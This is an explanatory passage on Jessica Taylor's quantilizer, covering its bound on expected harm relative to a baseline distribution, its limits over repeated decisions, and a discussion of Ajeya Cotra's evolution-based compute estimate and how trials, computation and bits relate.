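Jessica Taylor's quantilizer, proposed in 2016, draws an action at random from the top-scoring fraction q of a baseline distribution, such as the actions a person might take, instead of choosing the highest-scoring action. No action can therefore become more than 1/q times as likely as it was under the baseline. The relative entropy from the baseline is log₂(1/q), or about 10 bits for the top thousandth.

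A quantilizer makes no action more than 1/q times as likely as it was under the baseline. So for any kind of harm c(x) that is never negative,

expected harm = Σ P(x) c(x) ≤ (1/q) Σ Q(x) c(x)

where P is the quantilizer's distribution and Q is the baseline. If people would cause a disaster one time in a million, a quantilizer that uses the top thousandth of their actions causes one at most one time in a thousand. Nobody needs to know in advance which actions are dangerous. Taylor also proved that no other method offering this guarantee against every possible harm achieves a higher expected score.

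Best-of-1,000 selection has the same limit on harm but applies only 8.5 bits. Limiting relative entropy alone restricts harm far less. In the heavy-tailed example, a change of 0.12 bits made extreme errors 10,000 times as likely, but a quantilizer applying 0.12 bits can make any outcome at most 1.09 times as likely.

The guarantee is useful only if the baseline is safe enough. If people would cause a disaster one time in 500, it puts no useful limit on the risk from a quantilizer that draws from the top thousandth of their actions. The guarantee also weakens over a series of decisions, because the factors multiply. Taking the better half of the options 20 times could make some sequences about a million times as likely as under the baseline. The limit applies to good results as well as bad ones. If success is a 40-bit result under the baseline, a 10-bit quantilizer has at most a 1 in 2^30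 chance of success, or about one in a billion.

### Trials, operations and bits

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy, estimated how much computation evolution had used to produce human intelligence. She counted the operations performed by all nervous systems since the first neurons. She assumed that around 10^21 animals were alive at a time, mostly about as complex as tiny worms, and that each performed around 10^4 operations a second. Over roughly a billion years, that comes to about 10^41 operations.

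Cotra used this figure as one of several guesses at how much computation it might take to train a transformative AI, and gave it a weight of 10%. A million chips, each performing 10^15 operations a second, would need about 3 trillion years to do that much. No training run has come near it, yet AI systems have proved theorems such as the 9/4 result, so the figure was much too high as a requirement for research mathematics, at least.

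The forecast's estimate could be too high, because it assumed that a machine search might be as wasteful as evolution. Most of those 10^41 operations went into moving, feeding and escaping, and natural selection acted only on the number of offspring that resulted. A training algorithm can use a gradient for every weight. The estimate could also be too low, as Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom had pointed out in 2012. Only planets where intelligence evolved have anyone to make the calculation, so Earth may have been unusually lucky.

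If the animals lived for about a month each, there were some 10^31 lives. Blind sampling with one trial per life would find only a 103-bit result, whereas Kimura estimated that selection had accumulated about 10^8 bits since the Cambrian period began.

Trials, computing time and bits can't be converted into one another at a fixed rate. One trial in AlphaEvolve can take a few seconds or 100 hours of computing. The number of trials per bit depends on whether the search can accumulate its gains. Bits can also measure different things. The 5.3 million bits for DeepSeek-R1-Zero are an upper limit on how much it could learn from its rewards, not a measure of how improbable its answers were.
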